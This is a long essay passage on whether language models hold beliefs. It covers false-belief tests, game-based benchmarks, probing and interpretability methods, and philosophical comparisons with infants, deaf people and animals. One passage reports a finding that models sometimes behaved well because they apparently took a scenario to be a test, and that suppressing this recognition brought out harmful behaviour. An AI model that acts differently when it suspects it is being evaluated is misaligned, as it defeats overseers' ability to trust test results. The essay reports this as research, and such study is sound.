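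Suppose B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. An opponent then moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. B will have to say what is in the bag, so the model should spend half a point to tell B about the ball. If B's belief is already correct, the model should pass. A model that always told B, or always passed, would be right half the time.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When they had to choose an action immediately, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance at any of the tasks. The most recent ones matched people at judging what other players believed and whose side they were on. When models could write out their reasoning first, even older ones did well at this, and the best got nearly everything right. The human group had only ten people, recruited through online channels about AI alignment. Ackerman uses their scores to show that people can do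 the tasks, not to rank the models against them.

Ackerman also asked six models a standard false-belief question about the same scenarios, and they answered correctly 99.7 per cent of the time. But models that had succeeded at some of the tasks chose the right action in only 64.3 per cent of the cases where they had to distinguish a true belief from a false one. Their usual error was to tell a teammate something the teammate already believed.

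Perhaps their developers had trained them to be informative. To test such explanations, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, under the same rules. The models were then right 97.4 per cent of the time. So they could follow the rules and hold information back, but when they did not write out their reasoning, they often failed to work out the players' beliefs from the story in a form they could act on.

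Another comparison suggests that the successful models were keeping track of beliefs. Adding irrelevant events to a story hardly affected them, but they did worse when players' beliefs changed more often, for example when a belief became false and then true again. The number of belief changes should not affect a system that only recognised the type of story. However, beliefs in the game often change because somebody moves an object, so the models may have lost track of the object instead of the belief.

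Models did badly when the question concerned their own knowledge. For example, the model's character might put a stapler in the bag and leave while others are still in the room. The character will then have to name what is in the bag. Ackerman counts asking the teammate as correct, because somebody may have moved the stapler. No model did much better than chance at this without writing out its reasoning.

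The scoring is open to question, though. Asking loses half a point and secures one, a net gain of 0.5. Passing gains one point with probability *p*, the chance that the stapler is still there. A player who thinks *p* is more than a half should therefore pass, even if she is aware that she doesn't know whether it is there. But the models also did poorly when Ackerman only questioned them about their own knowledge, answering correctly 61.5 per cent of the time, so sensible gambling can't fully explain their results.

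In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), Sohail, Zhong and colleagues used games in which a player does better by predicting an opponent. In one, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 people who played. The researchers report that in a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted to opponents of different skill better than people did, although the people had only three seconds per choice.

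The opponent in both games was an algorithm that responded to the player's moves. The people thought they were playing against another person, but the algorithm had no beliefs for them or the models to discover. Some models also earned more without predicting well. When the researchers told Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the employer's choice before making its own, its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance. Good results in such games therefore don't show that a player has worked out what the opponent will do, let alone what the opponent believes.

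### What a pass or a failure is worth

Psychologists designed the false-belief test for children, who have watched people all their lives but can't draw on thousands of similar stories. For a child, thinking about what the character believes may well be the easiest way to get the answer. A model has been trained on far more stories, and matching the test to similar ones may be easier than working out what the character believes. The test can therefore be a good measure of understanding in children and a poor one in models, even if both give the same answers.

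A new test also becomes less useful once it is public. Ackerman designed the game to be unlike anything in the models' training text, but later models may have been trained on the paper describing it.

A model can also fail a test because it misreads the question, as R1 seems to have done with one of de Haan and colleagues' stories. In the story, a friend tells Jake that a box labelled "nike shoes" contains toys, and Jake believes him. R1 had to judge as true or false the statement that Jake, who loves shoes, is delighted when he reads the label. It worked out that Jake believed his friend and had no reason to be delighted, but then took the statement for part of the story and answered "true".

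The kind of mistake a model makes can be more informative than the number of mistakes. Adults who know where an object is tend to overestimate the chance that someone who is mistaken about its location will look there. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the question of whether models share this bias, which would be some evidence that they reach their answers as people do. However, o1-preview erred in the opposite direction, treating people as mistaken when they were not.

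### Reading a model's internal activity

A model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and recalculates the list in a series of stages, called layers. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers in the middle layers will represent, so researchers have to find out, for example with a probe.

To build a probe for false belief, one might run several hundred stories through a model and record the list of numbers *h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*ₙ at one layer after the last word of each story. In half the stories, the character is mistaken. A computer then looks for weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ and a constant *b* such that the sum

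*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

is positive when the character is mistaken and negative when she isn't. Finally, one tries the same weights on stories that played no part in choosing them. If the sign is nearly always right, the model's activity contains information about whether the character is mistaken.

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Wentao Zhu and colleagues found that simple probes could detect from a model's activity whether a belief was true or false from different characters' points of view.

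But the model might not use the information that a probe finds. To find out whether the information affects the answer, researchers stop the calculation partway, change the numbers in the direction the probe has identified, and let the calculation finish. If those numbers represent the character's belief, pushing them from "mistaken" towards "not mistaken" should change the model's answer about where she will look, but not its answer about where the object is.

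Zhu and colleagues made changes of this kind and reported "dramatic changes" in the model's performance on the tests. This result is persuasive only if the effect is specific to the direction they chose, since a large enough change in any direction will probably spoil a model's answers. An equally large change in a random direction is therefore a useful comparison.

The rule that people look for things where they last saw them is a problem here too. In most false-belief stories, the mistaken character left before somebody moved the object. A probe might detect only that she left before the move, and changing the numbers it reads would still affect the answer if the model relied on the rule. To tell whether a model represents her belief or only what she last saw, researchers could use stories in which she misses the move but somebody tells her about it, as in the experiment with infants and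 the ball in the cup. A representation of her belief should change when she is told, but a record of what she last saw should not. Researchers who look inside a model therefore still need Bennett's method of varying the circumstances.

### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the Jacobian lens, lists words that the model's activity at a given moment makes it more likely to output, either then or later. With an ordinary probe, the researcher has to decide what to look for.

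The lens starts from the question of how a small change in the middle of the calculation would affect what comes out at the end. For each layer, the researchers averaged this effect over 1,000 pieces of text:

*J* = E[ ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(middle) ]

Here *h*(middle) is the list of numbers at that layer, *h*(final) is the list at the last layer, for the same word or a later one, and E stands for the average. Multiplying the current activity by *J* estimates its usual effect on the last layer. The model's final step then converts this estimate into a score for each word in its vocabulary. Averaging identifies the words that the activity generally makes the model more likely to produce, not just those it is about to produce in this particular text.

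When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote the numbers. The lens also showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the request or the answer. In other cases, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in code or recognised a face in an image.

The researchers then changed the activity, for example by swapping how strongly two words were present in it. They report that the model uses these representations for several purposes. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active, the model can recall its capital, currency or continent. When the researchers suppressed the whole set of representations, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning. This is good evidence that fluency and reasoning depend partly on different processes in the model.

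Sellars's verbal behaviourism equates thinking with a short-term tendency to say something, and the lens detects something like that tendency. These tendencies affect what the model does even when it never says the words, so they also resemble the inner episodes that Jones posited.

The lens mostly shows single words, and a word like "France" is neither true nor false by itself, as a thought must be. "Halfway" comes closer, because it appears while the model is counting and would be wrong if the model had only just started. The researchers also found that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes became active during tests of a model's behaviour in invented situations. Removing those representations sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. This would be expected if the model had been behaving well because it took the situation to be a test. A state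 that affects behaviour in this way is more like a belief than a mere association with the word "fake" would be.

This matters for false-belief tests because researchers can only guess whether a model has recognised a disguised story unless it writes that it has. The lens might show recognition even when the model's output doesn't mention it.

The researchers acknowledge that the lens misses many ideas that take more than one word to express, and that its results for about the first third of the layers are mostly unintelligible. They work for the company that makes the model, so independent checks are especially valuable. Questions from the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache led to some changes in the work before it appeared, and they comment on it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Hugging Face's *J-Space* applies the lens to a small example on an open model,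 and points out that the findings don't show whether Claude has experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question.

Developers can influence what the lens finds by training the model. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Afterwards, words such as "honest" became active even when nobody interrupted, and the model behaved better. Removing these representations undid most of the improvement, so they were affecting its behaviour. But because training can make "honest" active, finding the word with the lens does not by itself prove that a model is honest.

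### Whether inner evidence adds what behaviour lacks

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that such findings count as evidence of understanding, provided that we first define understanding. They define it as a grasp of how things are connected, and distinguish three levels. A model has conceptual understanding if it links many descriptions of the same thing to one internal representation. It understands the state of the world if it connects these representations into facts and keeps up with changes. It has principled understanding if it has learned a compact method that covers many cases it would otherwise have to memorise.

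Their main example of the conceptual level is work by Adly Templeton and colleagues, who found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern became active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. It reached its highest levels only for that bridge, so it didn't represent bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

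The absurd answer shows that the pattern affects what the model says. Anyone who has the concept of a bridge should know that it doesn't apply to a computer program, but this mistake is only weak evidence that the pattern isn't a concept, because the researchers had forced the pattern to be active when it was irrelevant. The pattern's appropriate response to different descriptions of the bridge is better evidence of how the model normally uses it.

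Grokking is an example of the principled level. A model that has apparently only been memorising its training examples suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. As it does so, it usually becomes simpler inside, as if one method had replaced a long list of answers. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models are always rough versions of Block's lookup machine.

Beckmann and Queloz think that the same model uses memorised text and shallow shortcuts alongside better methods, so we have to ask how it handles each task before concluding that it understands. This could explain why a model solves one false-belief story and fails a version with a transparent bag. It also means that a model with a good internal representation of belief in one set of stories may not use it in another. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, similarly rejects the claim that models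 have no understanding, but warns against treating their fluent style as evidence of beliefs or desires.

The evidence on false belief is incomplete by the standard of the bridge. Zhu and colleagues found activity that varies with what characters believe and affects the model's answers. Researchers would still have to show that this activity represents belief and not just who was in the room. For principled understanding, the same method would also have to handle labels, moved objects, and news that a character hears from someone else.

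This kind of evidence could raise the probability that a model understands more than another correct answer would, because a system that only recognised familiar stories would be unlikely to contain one state that followed a character's belief through all these changes and guided its answers each time. But this evidence also depends on behaviour. Researchers decide what a pattern represents by comparing it with texts whose meaning they already know, and they check its role by watching what the model does. It also would not persuade Searle, who thinks that no calculation amounts to understanding.

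Evidence from inside a model can add most where its behaviour is ambiguous. Suppose a model says that someone looking at a mislabelled, transparent bag of popcorn believes the label. That answer alone could not show where the model went wrong. If a well-tested probe showed that the model represented the person as knowing the bag held popcorn, the error would have arisen between that representation and the answer. If the probe showed that the model represented the person as mistaken, the model would have misunderstood the person's situation.

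## Whether what holds for children and deaf people holds for language models

We attribute thoughts to deaf people without a language, to infants and to animals largely because of what they do. Someone could argue that we should treat language models in the same way:

1. The behaviour of language-deprived deaf people, infants and some animals justifies us in attributing thoughts to them.
2. If certain behaviour justifies attributing thoughts to one being, the same behaviour justifies attributing them to any other, unless the two differ in some relevant way.
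3. Language models behave in the same way as these people and animals.
4. Language models do not differ from them in any relevant way.
5. So we are justified in attributing thoughts to language models.

Cases such as the deaf boy who refused medicine and the infants who kept searching a box support the first premise well. Descartes relied on infants' human nature instead, but that doesn't tell us what they think. The second premise is reasonable because it makes an exception for relevant differences. Without that exception, we would have to conclude from a hoverfly's stripes that it can sting.

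The third premise is false as it stands. Ildefonso crossed a border and found work without being able to describe either, whereas a text-only model can only describe them. The model's behaviour would match that of a speaker, such as a stranger who answers letters, but people and animals without language would not support an argument based on that comparison. They show that a being can think without speaking, which doesn't establish that speech alone is a sign of thought.

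These cases are still useful for testing claims that language models lack something thought requires. If a language-deprived deaf person, an infant or a dog lacks the same thing and still thinks, then thought doesn't require it. This rules out fluent speech and an understanding of false belief, since the Nicaraguan home signers who lacked that understanding plainly had beliefs. But a difference can pass this test and still be irrelevant. Deaf people, infants and dogs all have lungs and language models don't, but that doesn't show that thought requires lungs. Anyone who proposes a difference must also explain why thought would depend on it.

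| | Speech | Action in the world | Shared biology | Source of the behaviour | Later testimony | Known deflationary explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-deprived deaf people | None, though many use home sign | Rich: work, travel, trade | Full | Their own experience, and copying other people | Sometimes, after they learn to sign or write | Copying; shopping habits that need no exact numbers |
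| Infants | None or a few words | Looking, searching, pointing, helping | Full, but immature | Growth and experience | Almost none, because they forget | Interest in what is new; a rule about where people last saw things |
| Animals | None, though many have calls | Rich, and different in each species | Partial | Evolution, experience and sometimes training | None | Unintended cues; habits; fixed responses |
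| Language models | Fluent on almost any subject | None if text-only; some through software, cameras or robots | None | Human text, then people's ratings | Many statements, but from the same training | Memorised text; familiar types of story; imitation of human style |

### Action without speech, and speech without action

The evidence about a text-only model is almost the reverse of the evidence about the others. A man who has no language could hardly keep a job without beliefs, but we often can't tell exactly what they are. A model produces sentences with exact content, such as "The shop shuts at six", but we can't tell whether it believes anything. Further sentences may clarify what the belief would be without making it much more likely that there is one.

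Testimony is also less helpful with a model. Harvey Peet's pupil wrote that he had once believed someone made thunder with a grindstone, and his answer was informative because no teacher had taught him to say it. A model's statement about its own thinking comes from the same training as the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

In 2026 many models accept images and operate software as well as handling text, and developers have used some to control robots, which narrows the gap. Suppose a woman tells the model managing her calendar that her dentist has moved Tuesday's appointment to Thursday. Any model can reply "Noted", but if this one also changes the entry, cancels Tuesday's taxi and turns down an invitation for Thursday, a single belief about the appointment would explain all three actions, which is the kind of evidence Jonathan Bennett wanted from animals.

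The model may be imitating what people do when appointments change, having learned this from human examples. But it also has to cancel the right taxi, and it could not have learned which one that was from text written before the appointment changed. A successful action is therefore harder to explain by imitation alone than a suitable remark.

Giving a language model images does less to make it comparable to an infant if a person chooses the images. An infant who can't see behind a box can crawl round it, but a model given one photograph can't get another view. If a robot goes to look when it lacks information it needs, and then changes its plan to fit what it finds, its behaviour begins to resemble an infant's search for a toy. If the robot drops the toy, the cause may be a clumsy hand rather than a false belief, and experimenters have to allow for the same possibility in infants.

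### Interpretationism

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way of dealing with machines that doesn't depend on what they are made of. We take what he calls the intentional stance towards something when we predict its behaviour by supposing that it has certain information and goals and will act sensibly on them. His example, which Nyiri discusses in *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Machine Consciousness*, is a chess computer. A human opponent can't work out its next move from its circuits or program, but can often predict it by asking what the best move would be.

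By itself this is only advice about prediction. Interpretationism adds that having beliefs just is being open to this kind of interpretation. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes a pure version, which requires only that a system be interpretable, from a supplemented version that adds conditions. The pure version may imply that a thermometer has beliefs. Dennett avoids this by requiring that attributing beliefs to a system explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does.

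Interpretationism is attractive because it applies one standard to everyone. We credit the deaf man with beliefs because they make sense of what he does, without first checking for anything else. If beliefs make equally good sense of what a machine does, refusing to attribute them to it looks like prejudice. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that, on every viable theory of this kind, language agents (systems that use a language model to plan and act) have beliefs and desires.

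But Dennett's condition gives different results for different pieces of behaviour. In the story of the flower in plain sight, people could predict Claude's answer better by expecting the usual solution to a familiar puzzle than by supposing that Claude had a belief about what the boy could see. Beliefs explain the rearranged appointment better. By the same standard, Clever Hans doesn't count as doing arithmetic, because people could predict his taps from how the questioner's head moved, but he could still have had other thoughts.

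Dennett did not always think verbal behaviour was enough. Nyiri quotes his 1969 view that only a being "non-verbally active in the world" could understand. Dennett thought a computer that had read about the Taj Mahal might reply that the building must be beautiful, but that a request from the computer to go and see it would be a hoax unless the computer could perceive. In 1980 he called programs that perceive and act only through language "bedridden". Requiring non-verbal activity does not exclude deaf people, infants or dogs, who all act without words.

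In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models have internal states that represent the world, but they leave open whether the models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. They think the models' behaviour in games suggests such dispositions but does not establish them.

A belief is supposed to be stable enough to guide many actions over time, but a page of instructions can turn the same model from a formal assistant into a shy young person who uses slang. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, some researchers describe this as role-play and warn against taking the character's words as expressing an inner self. If one character writes that a train leaves at nine and another that it leaves at ten, it is unclear which time the model believes, if either.

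Infants and dogs quickly change what they want, but telling a dog to be someone else doesn't give it a new set of beliefs. A language model's apparent beliefs can change with the character it is told to play. This is a real difference, but it counts against only some attributions of belief. If the model books the nine o'clock train whichever character it is playing, it plausibly believes that the train leaves at nine.

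### Starting from what ChatGPT appears to do

Cappelen and Dever (2025) go further in *Going Whole Hog*, holding that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026). They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands us when we ask for the capital of France, and then ask what else must be true of something that can do this. They do this instead of starting from a theory of belief and asking whether ChatGPT satisfies it.

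Cappelen and Dever identify two mistakes that critics often make. One is to infer from a correct description of how a model works that the model is "just" that. A model that predicts text may also do other things, just as a hundred-dollar bill is made of cotton and linen fibres but still has value. A critic could add that text prediction explains everything the model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that this would need proof, and that a critic who leaves understanding off the list of things to explain has already assumed that the model doesn't understand.

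The other mistake is to infer from poor performance that something has no mind. Children give irrelevant answers, make things up and burst into tears because of an imaginary friend, but we don't doubt that they think. Cappelen and Dever imagine aliens with perfect memories who deny that humans have minds because we can't recall what happened 742 days ago.

They are right about both mistakes, but avoiding them gives us no reason to believe that a model thinks. We can overlook a child's odd answers because so much of what the child does makes sense only if the child has beliefs. Failures can also be informative when they occur in the same task that seemed to show understanding, as the digger wasp's do.

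Simple observations can also mislead. People who saw a deaf child kneeling and assumed the child was praying were right that the child was thinking, but sometimes wrong about what. People who interpret a language model's behaviour in the same way could be wrong about whether it is thinking at all, as well as about what it is thinking.

Cappelen and Dever respond to the comparison between language models and ELIZA by arguing that ELIZA's appearance of understanding soon vanishes in conversation, whereas a language model's doesn't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* answers that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. The second point holds when users see what they expect to see. It is weaker when users deliberately try to expose the illusion, because apparent understanding that survives many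 different attempts is harder to dismiss as illusory.

Another position, between full understanding and none, is that a model's sentence "The bridge is closed" could be meaningful, and true or false, without expressing a belief of the model's. Words likewise keep their ordinary meaning when people say things they don't mean, as a doctor does in an example from *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*.

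### Using animal tests on machines

If an experiment is good evidence about a crow or an ape, it seems unfair to ignore the result when a machine passes. Dung (2023) defends this view for consciousness in *Tests of Animal Consciousness are Tests of Machine Consciousness*, arguing that the most reliable tests for animals also work for machines, provided that the machine is not "ad hoc". His earlier paper, *Assessing tests of animal consciousness*, examined how strongly different kinds of behaviour support attributing experiences to animals.

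One of Dung's tests uses masking, in which an experimenter shows a picture very briefly and then immediately shows another, so that people don't notice the first. People can still use the first picture for some tasks but not others. If masking took away the same group of abilities in a machine, Dung would count that as a reason to treat the machine as conscious.

He takes the idea of ad hoc AI from the philosophy of science, where an ad hoc hypothesis is an assumption added to save a theory from an awkward result. An engineer could similarly build a machine to pass a particular test by a trick, and if it passed, we would learn only that the trick worked.

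Dung's argument is about consciousness, but it is at least as plausible for thought. Developers do not usually build language models to pass the false-belief test, so the models aren't ad hoc in the simplest sense. But their training text contains the test and its answer, which can have much the same effect. A better experiment would use unfamiliar objects and a test that the training text doesn't describe. Researchers could let a model control a robot, give it experience of either a see-through or an opaque barrier, and check where it expects someone behind that barrier to search.

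Excluding ad hoc machines would be unfair if the rule applied only to machines, since people can train animals and children for tests too. Von Osten rewarded his horse Hans for tapping correctly, and some teachers drilled deaf pupils in phrases they didn't understand. Such training is a reason for discounting the performance it produced, but not for concluding that the horse or the pupil has no thoughts. Likewise, if a model has memorised a test, we should discount its result without concluding that it has no thoughts.

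A harder objection is that a test might work for animals only because their brains resemble ours. If the same behaviour has the same kind of cause in people and apes, we can interpret it the same way in both. A machine may produce the behaviour in a quite different way, so a single pass should count for less in a machine than in an ape. A large and varied set of passes would still be good evidence, because each new test makes it harder to explain the results without thought.

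### Connecting words with things

Language models can often work out what a remark implies. In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a speaker praises a colleague only for always being on time, and a model can infer that the speaker may not think much of him otherwise. Researchers are still "deeply divided" over whether such an inference shows understanding.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thinks that what holds for children and deaf people does not hold for language models. In 1990 he described what he called the symbol-grounding problem, using the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more Chinese words, so to learn what they mean, the learner has to connect at least some of them with things outside the dictionary.

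Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, applies this to ChatGPT. He separates words like "if", which have only formal uses, from words like "cat", which refer to something. Only the words that refer need grounding, and they make up at least 95 per cent of a vocabulary. People ground some of them directly, by sensing and handling things, and can then learn others from descriptions. Someone who has seen horses and horns can learn "unicorn" from one sentence. A text-only model has only descriptions. Harnad therefore contrasts Turing's typed test with a harder one, in which a robot must match what people can do in the world as well as what they can say.

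This is the most promising of the proposed differences. It doesn't exclude deaf people, infants or dogs, because they all perceive things and act on them, and it doesn't exclude Helen Keller, because it doesn't require any particular sense. There is also a clear reason to think it matters, since a belief that the box is empty has to be about a box.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a causal chain does connect cats with the model's states, because cats cause people to write about cats, and what people write affects the model. This is too weak by itself, because a similar chain connects cats with a parrot that has learned to say "cat" from its owner. Goldstein and Levinstein also argue that a sufficiently capable system could form hypotheses about whatever produces the text it receives, as scientists do about things too small to see.

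Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a very intelligent octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to predict the islanders' messages without ever seeing the land. One islander then invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller think the octopus will be unable to respond properly. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that it is unclear what the octopus could represent.

Peet's pupils also formed hypotheses about things they couldn't see. The English boy thought the wind came from a gigantic pair of bellows, but he had felt the wind and used his mother's bellows. The octopus could similarly reason from what it knows of objects moving under water. A text-only model would have to form its first hypothesis having perceived only text.

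A language model may still learn a good deal. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, written as codes such as F5 and D6, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. They could tell from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Changing this activity also changed the moves the model produced.

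In another experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3, a text-only model, the names of reddish colours paired with the numbers computers use to display them. GPT-3 could then match the names of blue colours with their numbers. It had evidently learned from text how the colours are related.

These experiments show that a model can learn the structure of something it has never perceived, but not that it knows what has that structure. The Othello model would have learned the same thing if the codes had recorded lamps switching between two colours. A person blind from birth may also know that orange lies between red and yellow without having seen any of them. We readily say that such a person understands a lot about colour, but they have grounded many other words through touch and hearing.

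Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that the grounding objection doesn't apply to models with perceptual input. A camera connects "cat" with cats more directly than text does. But Harnad's harder test requires much more than labelling photographs, and neither side has established how much perception and action is enough. Infants presumably begin to have beliefs about objects long before they could match an adult, so passing that test in full can't be necessary for having beliefs.

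Harnad also holds that understanding a sentence feels like something. That brings in consciousness, and one can accept his argument about grounding without it.

Harnad's *Propositionality* says that "Mammals and birds do think", but denies that they think in propositions, which are statements with a subject and a predicate. A rabbit wants to escape from a predator, but the sentence "I want to escape from that predator" is our description of what it wants. Harnad believes that a being able to think one proposition could think any, because it could recombine the parts. So on his view the rabbit thinks without sentences. He holds that ChatGPT, by contrast, has no understanding even though it produces sentences.

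The rabbit can be wrong about where the predator is, and that is enough for a thought, though Harnad may be right that it has nothing like a sentence in mind. His argument that the ability comes all at once is hard to apply to Ildefonso. Harnad believes that human babies have the potential for this ability and that deaf children have the same drive towards language, expressed in gesture. If so, Ildefonso had presumably been able to learn language all along, but his beliefs about people and places did not depend on having learned it.

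### Shared biology

Every being that we know to think has a brain. People who attribute thought on the basis of shared biology see this as no coincidence. John Searle believed that brains have causal powers that no program supplies, and some later writers stress metabolism and the way living things maintain themselves. An animal needs to find food and avoid predators, so it can come to harm if it is wrong about where they are. A language model doesn't seem to face similar consequences when it is wrong.

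*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* presents the views that minds need a living body mainly as views about consciousness, where they are strongest. It is less obvious that beliefs need a living body. Beliefs about food may have evolved because they helped animals survive, but that doesn't mean only things that need food can have them. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can serve the same role as natural selection, because it keeps the internal settings that reduce a model's errors. The comparison is imperfect, since training rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true.

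Requiring shared biology doesn't exclude language-deprived deaf people or infants, who have human brains, but the requirement becomes harder to apply as animals become less like us. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) describes how researchers extended the study of cognition from primates and birds to bees and octopuses, and even to plants and slime moulds, which have no nerve cells. The idea behind this work, which the paper calls the cognition thesis, is that cognition can arise in very different structures if their parts are suitably arranged. Claims about slime moulds are open to doubt, but anyone who accepts that an octopus thinks already accepts that a brain built very differently from ours can think.

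Dung argues in *Consciousness without biology* that we can foresee scientific developments that would give us reason to attribute consciousness to some non-biological beings. If so, we can't now treat biology as a requirement for consciousness. One could make the same argument about thought. We can describe a robot that searches, notices its mistakes and changes its plans over many years, and it would be odd to decide in advance that none of this could count as evidence of thought.

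Shared biology is best treated as a reason to start with higher expectations for infants than for machines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before any test the odds that an infant has beliefs are 9 to 1, and the odds that a certain machine has them are 1 to 99. To raise the machine's odds to 9 to 1, its behaviour would have to be 891 times as probable with beliefs as without them. Three independent tests would be enough if the behaviour in each was ten times as probable with beliefs as without. Someone who is certain that a machine cannot have beliefs starts at odds of zero, which no evidence can change. That certainty needs an argument like Searle's, because the fact that all known thinkers are alive doesn't justify it.

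### What is like a human being

Ludwig Wittgenstein had a different reason for hesitating over machines. According to Nyiri, he wrote in the *Blue Book* that the trouble with "A machine thinks" is that the sentence itself seems nonsensical, like asking whether the number 3 has a colour, and not that nobody has yet built a machine that thinks.

Wittgenstein returned to the subject in the *Philosophical Investigations*. In section 281 he says that we can call something sighted or blind, conscious or unconscious, only if it is a living human being or resembles or behaves like one. In sections 359 and 360 he asks whether a machine could think, and answers that we say something thinks only if it is a human being or is like one. But he adds that we also say it of dolls, and no doubt of spirits, and advises us to look at the word "to think" as a tool.

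His remark is about how we use a word, so no experiment could simply refute it. Its implications depend largely on what "like" means. It can't mean looking human, because a doll looks more human than a dog does, and we only pretend that the doll thinks. Nor can it mean talking, because that would exclude infants and Ildefonso.

It can't mean belonging to our community either. Nyiri reports that Wittgenstein noticed that some people with mental disabilities may seem to talk "more automatically than we do", and connected this with others not treating them as full members of society. He also asked what a society made up entirely of deaf people would look like. The deaf children in Managua gave one answer when they created a language together. The abbé Sicard called an untaught deaf child a "walking machine", but he was describing how the child seemed to him, and the child was still thinking.

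An impression of likeness is unreliable in the other direction too, because it can grow stronger without any change in the models. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed three groups of people a video less than five minutes long that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. A fourth group watched no video. The 470 participants then rated how far models possess 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions and remembering things. The companion group gave higher ratings than the other groups, and the researchers found the same effect in a second study of 604 people.

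Wittgenstein's phrase "behaves like" is more useful. A dog that barks up the wrong tree behaves like a person who has lost sight of what he was chasing, because it goes where the cat would be if the dog were right. A text-only model is like us in what it writes, and a model that rearranges a week's appointments after one message is also like us in how it acts on information. Neither is like us when it writes that it is hungry. On this reading, we don't need a single answer to whether a model is like a human being. It may be enough like one for us to say that it believes an appointment is on Thursday, but not enough for us to say that it wants food.

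Nyiri thought that our use of the word "think" might change as people lived with computers. He cites the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who found in the 1980s that older children said computers "think" but do not "feel". Adults may come to talk in the same way. The change would reflect evidence if it happened because machines had begun to act on what they are told in many new situations. But if it happened only because machines had become familiar or friendly, "think" would have a wider use and we would know no more than before about whether a machine has beliefs.
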